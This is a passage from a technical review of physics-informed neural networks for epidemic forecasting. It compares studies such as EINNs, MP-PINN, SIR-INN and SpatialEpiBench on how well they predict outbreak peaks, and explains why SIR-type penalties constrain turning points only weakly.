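The equation penalty applies directly only to the auxiliary model and affects the main forecaster through the last term. If λ₃ is zero, the forecaster trains without the equations. Even with a large λ₃, it learns to match the auxiliary model on the training data, which does not guarantee that it will satisfy the equations in a new outbreak.

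Finally, the law does not have to be a compartmental model. The renewal equation calculates new infections from earlier ones:

iₜ = Rₜ × (w₁iₜ₋₁ + w₂iₜ₋₂ + …).

Here iₜ is the number of new infections on day t, and each w is the share of transmission that happens a given number of days after infection. The equation has no S, so a developer does not need to know how many people are susceptible.

If Rₜ can take any value each day, every possible curve satisfies the equation exactly, so penalising the residual has no effect. *Dynamics-informed deconvolutional neural networks for super-resolution identification of regime changes* (Vilar and Saiz, 2022) instead penalises the average absolute daily change in ln Rₜ, which favours long periods of constant transmission separated by a few sudden jumps. In the paper's reconstruction of past infections from death records, these jumps were usually within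 a day of the start or end of a lockdown or other major restriction.

They did not use this penalty to forecast, and by itself it would be poorly suited to predicting a turn. The penalty is lowest when Rₜ stays constant after the last observation. In the worked example, Rₜ is 2 × 0.85 = 1.7 when the data end. If it stays at 1.7, prevalence keeps growing at 0.14 per day, which is the same exponential growth that the SIR penalty rules out. To favour a turn, the loss would also need a term that lowers Rₜ as people become immune or change their behaviour.

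## What did the developers of physics-informed forecasters find?

Developers of physics-informed forecasters have mostly reported lower average errors than simple baselines or ordinary neural networks, but their tests give much less evidence about turning points. None of the four main studies systematically scored forecasts of peak dates, and the most detailed results around peaks come from two influenza seasons in Italy.

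### EINNs: combining the equations with other data

The two linked networks in *EINNs* combine epidemic equations with signals such as hospital admissions.

One of Rodríguez and colleagues' two networks, the time module, takes only the date as input. For COVID-19, they trained it with the SEIRM model, which adds an exposed group (E) for people infected but not yet infectious, and counts deaths (M) separately. The other network, the feature module, is a recurrent network, a type that includes the LSTM. It takes 13 signals, including mobility, symptom surveys, cases and hospital admissions, and makes the final forecast.

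Data exist for only one of the five groups in SEIRM, deaths. Rodríguez and colleagues found that this made the time module hard to train, so they penalized any rise in the susceptible group or fall in the recovered group. They also started training from parameters that a conventional solver had fitted. All the parameters can vary over time, with a small penalty for changes.

Automatic differentiation cannot directly give the feature module's rate of change, so the researchers estimate it with a method called gradient matching. Each module compresses its input into an embedding, a list of 20 numbers, before producing its output. If e is the time module's embedding, e_F the feature module's embedding and s_F the feature module's output, the chain rule gives

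ds_F/dt = ds_F/de_F × de_F/dt.

The program can calculate the first factor but not the second. Training therefore makes the two embeddings nearly equal, and the program substitutes the time module's rate of change:

ds_F/dt ≈ ds_F/de_F × de/dt.

It then puts this estimate into the SEIRM equations to get a residual for the feature module. Training has two stages because the embeddings can drift apart again if everything trains together. Once the embeddings match, the researchers freeze the layers that produce them and train only the output layers.

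The approximation has a weakness, since two curves can be close in value but have very different slopes. Adding a ripple of 0.01 × sin(100t) to a curve changes its value by at most 0.01 but its slope by up to 1.

In the main test, the researchers forecast weekly COVID-19 deaths up to eight weeks ahead for the United States and 47 states, on 14 dates between September 2020 and March 2021. They retrained every model on each date using only earlier weeks, but they used corrected counts instead of the figures available at the time. They had tuned the settings on data from before the test period.

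In the table, error is the sum of the absolute errors divided by total deaths. Correlation compares the eight weekly values in each forecast with the true values, and the table gives the median.

| Model | Error, 1–4 weeks | Error, 5–8 weeks | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| EINN | 0.38 | 0.66 | 0.46 |
| EINN without gradient matching | 0.49 | 0.79 | 0.03 |
| Time module alone | 0.64 | 0.72 | 0.24 |
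| Recurrent network, no equations | 0.86 | 0.96 | 0.08 |
| Recurrent network with a SEIRM penalty | 0.81 | 0.97 | 0.09 |
| SEIRM alone | 1.36 | 3.11 | 0.53 |
| Linear regression on the same signals (Lasso) | 0.66 | 0.67 | −0.18 |
| Last-value baseline | 0.62 | 0.74 | undefined |

The EINN had the lowest error at both ranges, but at five to eight weeks its advantage over linear regression was negligible.

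Correlation measures only the shape of a forecast. SEIRM had the highest correlation, but its errors at the longer range totaled three times the number of deaths. A high correlation also does not show that a model predicted a peak, because a forecast that keeps rising scores well whenever deaths keep rising.

A side experiment gives some evidence about peaks. It tested the EINN in five regions as the winter wave rose, from late November 2020 to early January 2021. National deaths peaked in January, so some of the eight-week forecasts would have included the peak. The EINN's correlation was 0.72 with the standard weight on the equations and 0.55 with ten times that weight. This evidence is limited because forecasts made in November mostly covered weeks of growth, and the experiment included no other models.

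The influenza test used the SIRS model and 14 Google search signals for ten US regions in the 2017–18 season. It was small. The *EINNs* paper reports 5,696 predictions per model, of which only 320 were for influenza, or four forecast dates per region. The other 5,376 were for COVID-19. The EINN's error one to four weeks ahead was 0.37, compared with 0.52 for a model that used only past values, and the EINN's correlation was 0.68. Linear regression had a correlation of −0.82, so its forecasts usually moved in the opposite direction to the real curve. This would happen if they kept rising after the peak.

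The time module alone had a correlation of −0.47 for influenza, even though its loss included the SIRS equations, possibly because the published loss has no collocation points after the forecast date.

In the ablations, removing gradient matching almost eliminated the correlation for COVID-19 but hardly changed the influenza errors. The version without gradient matching still learned from a physics-informed time module, so this comparison tests the method of transfer, not the equations themselves.

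Comparing the recurrent network with and without a SEIRM penalty comes closer to isolating the effect of adding equations to the loss. With the penalty, short-range error was only 6% lower and correlation was almost the same. For influenza, short-range error was 1.00 with the penalty and 0.67 without it.

### MP-PINN: separate parameters for each phase

*MP-PINN* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) divides the wave into phases, each with its own β and γ, to allow for lockdowns and other changes partway through. Two networks take the date and return S and I, and the penalty applies to every day of the wave, including the forecast period.

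The developers tested MP-PINN, which used two phases, on the number of people currently testing positive in 21 Italian regions. The models trained on 35 days of data, from 5 March to 8 April 2020, and forecast the next 97 days.

For simplicity, the researchers placed the phase boundary 30 days after the end of the training data, on about 8 May. They neither knew the boundary in advance nor estimated it. Their assumption about transmission after that date matters more, because training uses no data from the second phase and the loss therefore cannot determine β and γ there.

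Instead, Nguyen and colleagues set ranges by hand around the values they had fitted to the first 35 days. In the second phase, β could be anywhere from almost zero to twice its initial value, and γ could be one to three times its initial value. At the middle of both ranges, β is unchanged and γ has doubled, which halves R0, so the ranges favour a faster decline. The researchers call this a strong prior and acknowledge that the later parameters are hard to estimate without one. They also chose the prior four years after the wave, when the wave's course was well known.

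Their error measure divides the absolute error by the average of the forecast and true values. Over the first 30 days, the best physics-informed score was 0.197, compared with 0.346 for a conventional SIR model. Forecasts that were consistently 22% and 42% too high would produce these scores. After 30 days, MP-PINN scored 0.683 and the SIR model 0.800, both equivalent to forecasting more than twice the true value.

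Italy's national count of current cases peaked around 19 April, 11 days after the training data ended and almost three weeks before the assumed second phase began. The model's forecast of that peak therefore had to depend on the first-phase parameters. The second phase could mainly improve the forecast of the decline.

The study does not report how accurately it forecast peak dates, and its percentage error measure weights days with few cases as heavily as days near the peak. It also made only one forecast per region. All 21 regions were under the same national lockdown, so their results are far from independent.

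An ordinary network did relatively well over the first 30 days but failed at longer range. This is a weak comparison, because the network took only the date as input.

### A nine-equation model for California

Qian and colleagues forecast weekly COVID-19 cases, deaths and hospital admissions in California. Their epidemic model has nine equations, which follow people from infection to diagnosis, hospital and death, and include reporting delays.

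A second network estimates the time-varying transmission rate, mobility and cumulative vaccine doses. It trains on real mobility and vaccination data, which can influence the transmission rate indirectly because all three outputs share the network's weights. But the network takes only the date as input, so its future transmission rates are extrapolations.

The first forecast used 17 weeks of data, starting in July 2020. The researchers then added a week at a time, retraining the model and forecasting the next four weeks at each step, until spring 2022. They left out the end of the series, where a small, incomplete wave followed the two major ones. This removed a chance to test whether the model could predict a change from falling to rising.

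The table gives errors four weeks ahead, divided by the error of a naive forecast that repeats recent values.

| Model | Cases | Deaths | Hospital admissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physics-informed network | 0.85 | 0.89 | 0.74 |
| Network without the equations | 1.65 | 1.84 | 0.97 |
| GISST | 0.76 | 0.34 | 0.89 |
| Simple recurrent network | 0.92 | 0.99 | 1.03 |
| GRU, a more complex recurrent network | 0.90 | 1.03 | 1.01 |
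| Transformer | 1.08 | 0.91 | 1.04 |

GISST fits the same compartmental model with conventional statistical methods. It was more accurate than the physics-informed network for deaths at every horizon and for cases at horizons of two weeks or more. The physics-informed network was better for hospital admissions.

The physics-informed network had lower errors than the other neural networks in these point forecasts, but not in every probabilistic forecast. Four weeks ahead, its WIS for cases was 0.94 times the naive forecast's, while the simple recurrent network's was 0.80 times. The paper's statement that its model consistently beat the other networks on both measures is therefore incorrect.

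The test also gave the model information that a forecaster would not have had at the time. Qian and colleagues chose the model's settings by comparing forecast scores, and they describe no separate period for doing so. They also set the width of the prediction intervals using the errors of the test forecasts.

Their ablation comes closer to testing the physics penalty than anything in the other three studies. Removing the equations roughly doubled the four-week error for cases and deaths, and raised it by 31% for hospital admissions. But it also removed the influence of the mobility and vaccination data, which affect the forecast only through the equations. The remaining network had only the date as input, like the ordinary network in the Italian test.

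Some of the benefit may come from general smoothing. The model had a standard penalty on large network weights, which contains no information about epidemics. Removing this penalty reduced accuracy for hospital admissions by 43% on average across the four horizons, while removing the equations raised the error by about 25% on average. For cases and deaths, the equations made more difference than the penalty.

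The estimated transmission rate did not follow the trend in reference values the researchers derived from public health data. They attribute this to partial observability, since only three of the nine quantities have data and none of those three appears in the equations that contain the transmission rate. When they supplied a few reference values during training, the estimate roughly followed the trend. The model could therefore forecast cases reasonably well on average without identifying the changes in transmission that cause many turning points.

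The accuracy scores cover all weeks together, with no separate results for peaks.

### SIR-INN: peak forecasts for Italian influenza

Rama and colleagues trained SIR-INN on simulated outbreaks with 1,068 pairs of β and γ, and R0 between about 0.75 and 2.5. For each forecast, they fitted β, γ and the starting date to the last five weeks of data on influenza-like illness, using a sampling method that gives a range of plausible values. β and γ stay constant within each forecast but can change from one week's forecast to the next.

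The developers tested the model on Italy's 2023–24 and 2024–25 seasons, using data that included each week's revisions. Its WIS, averaged over forecasts one to four weeks ahead, was 14% lower than the baseline's in the first season and 20% lower in the second.

Results around the peaks were mixed:

| Forecast made in | What happened | SIR-INN's forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Week 50 of 2023 | Peak in weeks 51–52 | Peak roughly anticipated, but slightly too low |
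| Week 50 of 2024 | A minor peak, then a rise to the main peak in weeks 4–5 of 2025 | Later rise missed |
| Week 2 of 2025 | Main peak in weeks 4–5 | Date nearly right, height slightly too low |
| Week 4 of 2025 | Main peak in weeks 4–5 | Date nearly right, height slightly too high |

The forecast from week 2 of 2025 was the clearest success, because it put the peak at nearly the right date two to three weeks ahead. Ten-week forecasts made around the 2023 peak were less accurate. They consistently put the peak too late, by up to four weeks, and tended to be too low before the peak and too high after it. However, the 90% interval of the forecast from week 50 contained all ten later values.

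SIR-INN probably predicts peaks by extending a slowdown that has already begun. Five weeks of data show roughly how high the curve is, how fast it is growing and whether growth is slowing. The model's three adjustable parameters are enough to match all three, and it can then continue the slowdown along an SIR curve to a peak. This works if growth keeps slowing, but a temporary pause looks much the same, which would explain why the model missed the rise in December 2024.

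The fitted parameters also do not describe the outbreak's real history. The median starting date was about 300 days before the fitted weeks, far too early for a seasonal wave. Rama and colleagues treat this date as a way to align the curve in time and describe the parameters as local approximations.

The prediction intervals were usually too narrow. The 90% intervals contained only 39% of outcomes in 2023–24 and 58% in 2024–25. This may be partly because the researchers assumed too little noise. They rescaled the data to a population of one million and assumed the counts follow a Poisson distribution, in which the standard deviation is the square root of the mean. A rate of 10 cases per 1,000 becomes 10,000 cases, with a standard deviation of 100, or 1% of the mean. Real surveillance data usually vary more than that.

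Training with a population of ten million also changed the WIS, lowering it by 14% in 2023–24 and raising it by 24% in 2024–25. Rama and colleagues describe the effect as minor, but the increase in 2024–25 removed nearly all of the model's advantage over the baseline.

They also compared SIR-INN with the models in Influcast, Italy's influenza forecasting hub, in 2023–24. SIR-INN's WIS was 0.98 times the baseline's, better than four of the eight team models. The ratio was 0.54 for the best mechanistic model and 0.57 for the hub's ensemble. The ranking is approximate because SIR-INN's score covers only national forecasts, while the other scores also cover regional ones.

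To see what the network contributed, the researchers replaced it with a numerical solver for the same SIR equations. In 2024–25, the average error was almost the same (1.98 with the network and 2.00 with the solver). The network's WIS was 9% lower, but the solver's 90% intervals had better coverage. The clearest gain from the network was speed, as the forecasts took 249 seconds instead of 444.

The researchers ran no ablation that removed the physics penalty. They tested penalty weights from 0.01 to 100 on simulated curves, but not zero. The simulated training data already follow the SIR equations, so an ordinary network trained on them might do about as well.

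### How much do these tests show about peaks?

Few of the forecasts could have tested whether a model predicts a peak. A model that forecasts weekly, up to four weeks ahead, makes only four forecasts of each peak. The table's counts are based on one main peak per region for COVID-19 deaths and for the Italian regions, two peaks for California, and one per influenza season.

| Study | Forecast dates before a peak | Data available at the time? | Physics penalty removed alone? |
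|---|---|---|---|
| *EINNs*, COVID-19 | About 4 per region | No, corrected counts | No, but a recurrent network was tested with and without a penalty |
| Nguyen and colleagues | At most 1 per region | Retrospective series, with later parameters set by hand | No, but an ordinary network was tested |
| Qian and colleagues | About 8 | Partly, but interval widths used test errors | Nearly, but this also cut off mobility and vaccination data |
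| Rama and colleagues | About 8 | Yes, with weekly revisions | No |

The EINN test has by far the most forecasts before peaks, but its published scores combine these with all its other forecasts. The regions it covers also went through the same national winter wave. Only the SIR-INN study both used the data available at the time of each forecast and described individual forecasts around each peak, but it covers just two seasons.

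The comparison models were mostly weak. None of the three COVID-19 studies compared its model with an official forecasting hub's ensemble. The EINN's error one to four weeks ahead was 39% lower than the last-value baseline's. The COVID-19 Forecast Hub's ensemble also beat its baseline by 39%, measured by WIS, in real time, though over a different period. Of the four models, only SIR-INN was tested against a hub's ensemble, and the ensemble's WIS was about 40% lower.

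Physics-informed networks had no consistent advantage over conventional methods of fitting the same equations. GISST was more accurate than the network for deaths and most forecasts of cases in California, and the SIR solver was nearly as accurate as SIR-INN in Italy. The equations may well have improved these forecasts, but a neural network was not always the best way to use them.

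## Do physics-based losses beat simpler models given the same task?

Two comparisons from 2026 test physics-based losses against simpler models more directly than the developers' own studies do, and neither found a consistent advantage. In one, a physics-informed network was less accurate than a conventional mechanistic model on simulated outbreaks. It was more accurate on a real outbreak, but both models did far worse there than the last-value baseline. In the other, adding epidemic equations to the training of existing neural forecasters hurt their accuracy more often than it helped.

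### The same equations, fitted in two ways

In a 2026 comparison, Rama and colleagues gave a physics-informed network and a mechanistic model the same epidemic equations and data. The equations follow 16 age groups from exposure to infection, then recovery or death. Both models used values from earlier research for the latent period (3.7 days), the infectious period (2.5 days), the contact rates between age groups and the risk of death at each age. They had to estimate R0, how the outbreak began and, for real data, the delay in reporting deaths.

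The network extends SIR-INN to these equations. The researchers trained it once, on solutions for 1,089 combinations of R0 and reporting delay, with a physics penalty at daily collocation points. As in SIR-INN, this penalty only helps the network approximate solutions of the equations, and a separate step fits those solutions to the outbreak.

The mechanistic model simulates the outbreak many times, with chance affecting how many people become infected or recover each day. It keeps 1,000 sets of parameters whose simulations come close to the data and continues those simulations to make the forecast.

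Both models forecast one to four weeks ahead, using data from all earlier weeks but giving more weight to recent ones. The test compares two ways of using the same equations. It does not measure what the physics penalty adds, because the researchers did not train a version of the network without it.

### Simulated outbreaks

The researchers simulated two outbreaks in a population like London's, with R0 values of 1.5 and 2, and added random noise of about 10% to the weekly infections. The table shows each model's weighted interval score (WIS) divided by the baseline's, and the share of outcomes inside the 90% intervals. It also includes the results for London, where the models forecast deaths.

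| Test | WIS, physics-informed network | WIS, mechanistic model | 90% coverage, network | 90% coverage, mechanistic model | 90% coverage, baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated, R0 = 1.5 | 0.22 | 0.19 | 55% | 100% | 58% |
| Simulated, R0 = 2 | 0.13 | 0.09 | 32% | 100% | 59% |
| London, first wave | 2.63 | 3.88 | 39% | 44% | 79% |

On the simulated outbreaks, both models had errors about 72–91% lower than the baseline's, depending on the error measure. The mechanistic model's errors were 14–28% lower than the network's.

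Both models also predicted the peak. Even four weeks ahead, the network's median forecast for the peak week was within 18% of the observed count, and the mechanistic model's was within 14%. In the faster outbreak, growth had slowed only slightly when these forecasts were made, so the models could not simply have extrapolated a visible slowdown.

This success depended on how much the models already knew. With latent and infectious periods of 3.7 and 2.5 days, an early growth rate of r per day implies

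R0 = (1 + 3.7r) × (1 + 2.5r).

A growth rate of 0.134 per day, for example, gives an R0 of 2. The models also had the correct population size, the correct assumption that almost everyone was susceptible at the start, and counts of all infections. With the current number of infections as well, the equations determine the date and height of the peak. Several of these values are unknown in a real outbreak, so early data rarely determine the peak.

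The simulated outbreaks also followed the same equations as the models, so this part of the study does not test what happens when the equations are wrong, as Rama and colleagues point out. The choice of equations can matter a great deal even in simulations. Su and colleagues found that a physics-based loss gave accurate forecasts from infection counts alone when outbreaks followed the SIR model, but not when immunity waned.

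The network's intervals were much too narrow, partly because they reflected only uncertainty about the parameters. The fitting step also assumed Poisson noise, as SIR-INN does. In a week with 100,000 infections, Poisson noise is about 0.3%, far below the 10% noise in the simulation. The mechanistic model's 50% intervals were too wide and contained 81–96% of outcomes.

### London's first wave

In the real test, the models forecast weekly COVID-19 deaths in London from March to July 2020. The network's errors were about 2.5–2.9 times the baseline's, and the mechanistic model's were 3.6–5.0 times the baseline's. Even one week ahead, each model's average absolute error was about twice the baseline's.

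The largest errors came while deaths were rising and around their peak in the week of 12 April. Apart from the first forecasts, both models predicted about twice the actual number of deaths one week ahead, and about four to seven times the actual number three to four weeks ahead. The baseline could not overshoot like this because its median forecast was always close to the latest count.

In the simulations, the outbreak turned because too few susceptible people were left, and the models' equations included that cause. In London, the turn followed a lockdown and changes in behaviour, and the models included neither. Deaths also lag behind infections, so they kept rising for about three weeks after the lockdown began on 23 March. With a constant transmission rate, both models projected that this growth would continue until too few susceptible people were left.

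In their final estimates, for mid-July, both models put R0 at about 1.64 and Rt at about 0.74. Rt in these models is R0 times the susceptible share of the population, so these values imply that about 45% of Londoners were still susceptible and 55% had caught the disease. The antibody survey by Ward and colleagues estimated that 13.0% of Londoners had antibodies by the same month. The models could match the decline in deaths only by assuming far more immunity than the survey found.

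It is less clear why the network did better than the mechanistic model in London. Rama and colleagues raise the possibility that a neural network is more flexible when an outbreak departs from the equations. That seems unlikely here. The network had finished training before the researchers applied it to London, and each of its curves depended on just three fitted numbers (R0, the reporting delay and the starting date), so it could not adapt to the data as a network trained directly on them could.

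A difference in how the equations handle reporting delays may explain more of the network's advantage. In the mechanistic model, every death is reported after the same delay. In the network's equations, a constant fraction of unreported deaths is reported each day, which spreads the reports out. With an average delay of 21 days, reported deaths in these equations would halve only about every 15 days even if deaths stopped completely. This should make the peak lower and the decline slower, and the network's forecasts differed from the mechanistic model's in both ways. The lower peak brought them closer to the actual deaths when errors were largest. If this explains the network's advantage, the advantage came from the reporting assumption and had little to do with the physics-based loss.

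When the researchers used only the last five weeks of data, weighted equally, the network's errors fell by 5–16% and the coverage of its 90% intervals rose from 39% to 62%, while the mechanistic model's results hardly changed. But the network's WIS was still 2.2 times the baseline's, so dropping the earlier weeks did not make up for the missing lockdown.

The London data also cover a single wave, and the researchers left out interventions and mobility to keep the comparison simple. They regard the results as a comparison of two particular models, not a general ranking of the two methods.

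### Adding equations to existing forecasters

*SpatialEpiBench*, which Lyu, Turcan and Wilder first posted in May 2026, tests a looser use of epidemic equations on many more outbreaks. Its 11 main datasets cover COVID-19, influenza-like illness and respiratory deaths, mostly in US states. It compares 11 neural networks that use data from neighbouring regions with three models that forecast each region from its own past: the last-value baseline, ARIMA and DLinear (a simple linear model).

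The researchers retrained the models every eight time steps on the most recent 100 observations. Each forecast used the latest 12 observations and extended up to 28 days ahead for daily data or four weeks for weekly data. For daily data, 100 observations cover just over three months, so many training periods would have contained no complete wave.

The researchers then added epidemic equations to the networks and to DLinear. Three of these additions share the same form. An extra branch of the model makes its own forecast from epidemic equations, and the training loss is

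Loss = error of the main forecast + λ × error of the branch's forecast,

where λ sets the weight of the second term. The fourth addition is the EINN-based loss described earlier, which also penalises the difference between the two forecasts.

| Addition | How the branch makes its forecast | What links it to the main forecast |
|---|---|---|
| SIR, counts | Estimates β and γ from recent data, then steps the SIR equations forward | Any weights the two share |
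| SIR, percentages | The same, but gives new cases as a share of the population | Any weights the two share |
| Next-generation matrix | Multiplies the latest counts by a matrix of transmission between regions | Any weights the two share |
| EINN | Uses networks trained with a penalty for breaking the equations | A penalty for differing from the main forecast |

In the two SIR additions, the branch follows the equations exactly, so there is no residual to penalise. The extra term penalises only the branch's errors in predicting the data. The next-generation matrix has no susceptible group, so it does not include the cause of an internal turn.

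### Why an extra branch may have little effect

Suppose the true count is 300, the main forecast is 500 and the SIR branch predicts 310. The SIR term depends only on the difference between 310 and 300, so it would stay the same if the main forecast changed to 400 or 600. The equations can therefore affect the main forecast only through the weights it shares with the branch. Sharing weights may help the network learn useful features of the data, but it does not require the main forecast to follow the SIR equations.

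The equations also constrain the branch only loosely. It can use new values of β and γ for every input window, and the researchers trained a separate model for each horizon, so the branch has to match only one future value per region at a time. One step ahead, doubling β doubles the predicted number of new cases, so the branch can produce almost any value and still satisfy the equations.

The EINN addition penalises the gap of 190 between the two forecasts. But training also moves both forecasts towards the true count, so if both learn to fit the training data well, the penalty will change little.

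These weak links could plausibly explain the disappointing results, but *SpatialEpiBench* did not test them separately. A useful test would be to train the same forecaster with a penalty applied directly to its output over the whole forecast period.

### Results with and without the equations

Without any additions, every model beat the last-value baseline on fewer than half of its forecasts, and almost all had substantially higher errors. During outbreaks, all but two were significantly worse than the baseline.

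Where the SIR, next-generation matrix and EINN additions helped, they often lowered a model's error by 5–15%. But no addition helped with every model and dataset, and adding one without checking whether it suited the data more often made forecasts worse.

Two additions that use no epidemic equations could help more than physics-based losses. One adjusts forecasts for the day of the week or the week of the year, and the other leaves zeros and extreme values out of training. Each lowered errors by more than 20% in some cases.

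The researchers also chose the best combination of additions for each model and dataset. This lowered errors by 9% on average, but many models still did worse than the baseline. The 9% is optimistic because picking the best-scoring of many combinations favours some that did well by chance. It also includes the effect of the two additions without equations, so it overstates what the equations contributed. Choosing combinations specifically for outbreaks did not change the conclusion.

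The researchers counted a period as an outbreak only when a statistical method detected a significant rise in a region's counts. The outbreak scores therefore measure how well models predicted growth, and do not isolate the weeks after a peak, when a forecast that keeps rising does worst.

During these periods, all the models strongly underpredicted cases. During a month-long COVID-19 outbreak in Missouri around New Year, for example, several models predicted only small increases and others detected the outbreak only near its end. These models missed the start or speed of the rise, which is a different error from predicting that a rise will continue past its peak. Outside outbreaks, the models slightly overpredicted cases.

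### When the baseline is easier to beat

Noisy data explain part of the baseline's advantage. Many daily series depend strongly on the day of the week, because clinics and laboratories report less at weekends. A last-value forecast made 7, 14 or 28 days ahead repeats the count from the same weekday. When the researchers removed zeros and extreme values from the scoring, many models' errors fell by 10–25%. For US COVID-19 cases, the models with their best additions then beat the baseline at nearly every horizon, but not in every dataset.

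The results also depend on the disease. A supplementary comparison in *SpatialEpiBench* averages errors for each disease and divides them by the baseline's errors. It includes three more datasets, covering Italian COVID-19 cases, US hospital regions and RSV.

| Data | Models using one region at a time | Networks using neighbouring regions |
|---|---|---|
| COVID-19 period, 12 datasets | 1.16 | 1.82 |
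| Influenza-like illness, 1 dataset | 0.76 | 0.87 |
| RSV, 1 dataset | 0.73 | 0.80 |

Both types of model beat the last-value baseline for influenza-like illness and RSV, which have more regular seasons. But for influenza-like illness, repeating the value from 52 weeks earlier also beat that baseline, with an error of 0.82 compared with 1.08. Beating the last-value baseline on a seasonal disease is therefore weak evidence that a model has learned how infections spread.

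To check whether the short training period was to blame, the researchers doubled it to 200 observations in five datasets. The best model's error fell in two, stayed the same in two and rose in one. It fell most for US COVID-19 cases, where DLinear's error went from 0.91 to 0.82. The check covered only the best model in each dataset, so a longer training period might still have helped some of the weaker networks.

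The benchmark paper lists several other limits. The benchmark scores single-value forecasts, so it does not show whether epidemic equations improve prediction intervals. It uses corrected data instead of the figures available at the time, and it does not systematically study interventions, mobility or other links between regions. A physics-based loss that allowed for changes in policy or behaviour could do better than these simple SIR additions.

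### Changing only the physics term

Few studies change only the physics-based loss and keep the network the same. EpiCastBench, for example, does not yet include forecasters that use epidemic equations, which Panja and colleagues list as a limitation.

*Epidemiology-informed Graph Neural Network for Heterogeneity-aware Epidemic Forecasting* (2024) reports one test that comes close to answering this question. Its model, HeatGNN, estimates S, I, R, β and γ for each place with small networks. It uses what these networks learn to identify places with similar epidemics, then combines data from those places to forecast. The researchers trained HeatGNN with and without its physics-based loss on three influenza datasets and averaged the results of five runs. The table shows how including the loss changed the root mean squared error.

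| Dataset | 2 weeks ahead | 3 weeks | 4 weeks | 5 weeks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 47 Japanese prefectures | −7% | −7% | −8% | −5% |
| 10 US regions | −14% | −13% | −10% | −10% |
| 49 US states | −3% | −2% | +3% | −1% |

The error was lower with the loss than without it in 11 of the 12 cases. This is the best evidence so far that adding such a loss can help an otherwise unchanged network. But the loss has two parts, and the researchers removed both together. One part penalises breaking an SIR equation, and the other penalises errors in the estimated number of infections. Some or all of the improvement could come from the second part, which gives the network extra training on the data.

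The SIR part also places few limits on the shape of the curve. As published, it includes only the equation for infectious people and lets β and γ change over time, so a curve that grows exponentially can still satisfy it. The penalty applies to the estimated infections, not directly to the final forecast. If the penalty helps, it probably does so by improving how the model groups similar places.

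The test used the last fifth of each dataset, with no retraining as new data arrived, no separate scores for peaks, and no last-value baseline. HeatGNN was more accurate than the neural networks Cola-GNN and EpiGNN in most of its comparisons, but both were less accurate than the last-value baseline in *SpatialEpiBench*. The datasets and procedures differ, so these results do not show whether HeatGNN would be more accurate than that baseline.

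*EPI-SST* (2026) reports a more tightly controlled test of epidemic structure. It compares a model that has the renewal equation built in with a version that replaces the equation with an unconstrained neural network, using the same data, forecast dates and random seeds. For COVID-19 hospital admissions, the version with the equation had the lower average error on all five measures. However, that version uses the equation to produce the forecast instead of adding a penalty for breaking it. The result is therefore evidence for building in epidemic structure, not for a physics-based loss.

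## When does a physics-based loss fail, and what else can carry the equations?

A physics-based loss cannot reliably predict when an outbreak will turn if the data do not reveal how many people are susceptible, if the transmission rate is free to vary, or if the equations leave out the cause of the turn. It can also fail because the network trains badly. Building the equations into the model avoids most of the training problems, but it does not solve the first three problems. The most successful hybrid models so far also rely on past seasons or extra data.

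### Hidden susceptibles

In simulations by Su and colleagues, a network trained with a physics-based loss made accurate forecasts from infection counts alone under the SIR model, but under the SIRS model it needed data on all three groups (susceptible, infected and recovered). With only infection counts, its SIRS estimates of the other two groups and of the outbreak's later course were wrong, even though the loss contained the correct equations.

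The infection curve reveals more about S in the SIR model than in the SIRS model. Adding the first two SIR equations gives

d(S + I)/dt = −γI.

A developer who knows γ and the starting state can therefore calculate S at any time by adding up the recoveries so far. With waning immunity, the equation becomes

d(S + I)/dt = −γI + δR,

where δ is the fraction of immune people who lose their immunity per day. Now S depends on δ as well. Data from the first rise contain little information about δ, because few people are immune by then and even fewer have lost their immunity.

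In the worked example with β = 0.4 and γ = 0.2, the first wave leaves 20% of people susceptible and 80% immune. Infections can grow again once 50% are susceptible. If we ignore waning during the wave, reaching that level takes about 85 days when immunity lasts 180 days on average, and 169 days when it lasts 360 days. The two outbreaks would look similar up to the first peak, but their troughs would be 12 weeks apart.

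Su and colleagues also compared how well different models predicted the timing of peaks. They adapted the EINN to use only the infection series, and trained one version with the SIRS equations and another with the SEIRM equations, which have no waning immunity. The table shows the average error in timing for the largest peak in the forecast period.

| Simulated outbreak | EINN with SIRS equations | EINN with SEIRM equations |
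|---|---|---|
| SIR | 1 time step early | 40 late |
| SIRS, constant rates | 56 early | 131 late |
| SIRS, rates that vary periodically | 1 late | 118 late |
| SEIRS (SIRS with an exposed group) | 52 early | 30 early |

On the SIRS outbreak with constant rates, the EINN with the correct equations was still 56 time steps early. It did much better when the rates varied periodically, probably because the training data then included at least one earlier wave.

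### A transmission rate that can vary

Letting β change over time allows for lockdowns, seasons or changes in behaviour, but it removes most of the constraint, as a free Rₜ does in the renewal equation. Rearranging the second SIR equation gives

β(t) = (dI/dt + γI) / (S × I),

and S follows from the infection curve as shown above. For almost any curve, this β(t) makes the SIR equations hold exactly. S must stay above zero, and prevalence must never fall at a rate faster than γ, because β would then have to be negative. Pollicott, Wang and Weiss (2009), in *Recovering the time-dependent transmission rate from infection data*, proved this result and extended it to models with waning immunity or an exposed group. They warn that it creates a serious danger of overfitting.

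Suppose the data in the worked example end a week before incidence peaks, with 6.9% of people infectious and 85% susceptible. The table shows four possible futures and the β each requires.

| Prevalence after the data end | Infectious on day 7 | Susceptible on day 7 | β just after the data end | β on day 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps growing at 0.14 per day | 18.4% | 57% | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| Follows the SIR model with constant β | 13.7% | 64% | 0.40 | 0.40 |
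| Stays level | 6.9% | 75% | 0.24 | 0.27 |
| Falls at 0.10 per day | 3.4% | 82% | 0.12 | 0.12 |

All four have a residual of zero at every collocation point, so the penalty does not favour any of them. The equations do exclude some futures. Growth at 0.14 per day would leave no one susceptible after about 13 days, and prevalence could not fall faster than 0.2 per day. Within those limits, the equations allow almost any turn on almost any date.

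The forecast then depends on how the model extends β past the data. In *A model learning framework for inferring the dynamics of transmission rate*, Ziarelli, Pagani and colleagues (2024) say that modelers usually hold β constant or extend it along a straight line, a polynomial or an exponential, and warn that a poor choice can seriously harm the forecast. Holding β constant gives the ordinary SIR forecast. If β comes from a network that takes only the date, as in Qian and colleagues' model of California, its future values depend on the network's activation function.

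The data also may not determine past values of β. Pollicott and colleagues point out that infinitely many transmission curves can reproduce the same infections, because the starting value of β is unknown. In the worked example, if only 42.5% of people were susceptible when the data ended, a β of 0.8 would produce the same prevalence and growth rate as a β of 0.4 with 85% susceptible. If β then stayed constant, prevalence would peak at 11% of the population after 7 days, instead of at 15% after 11 days.

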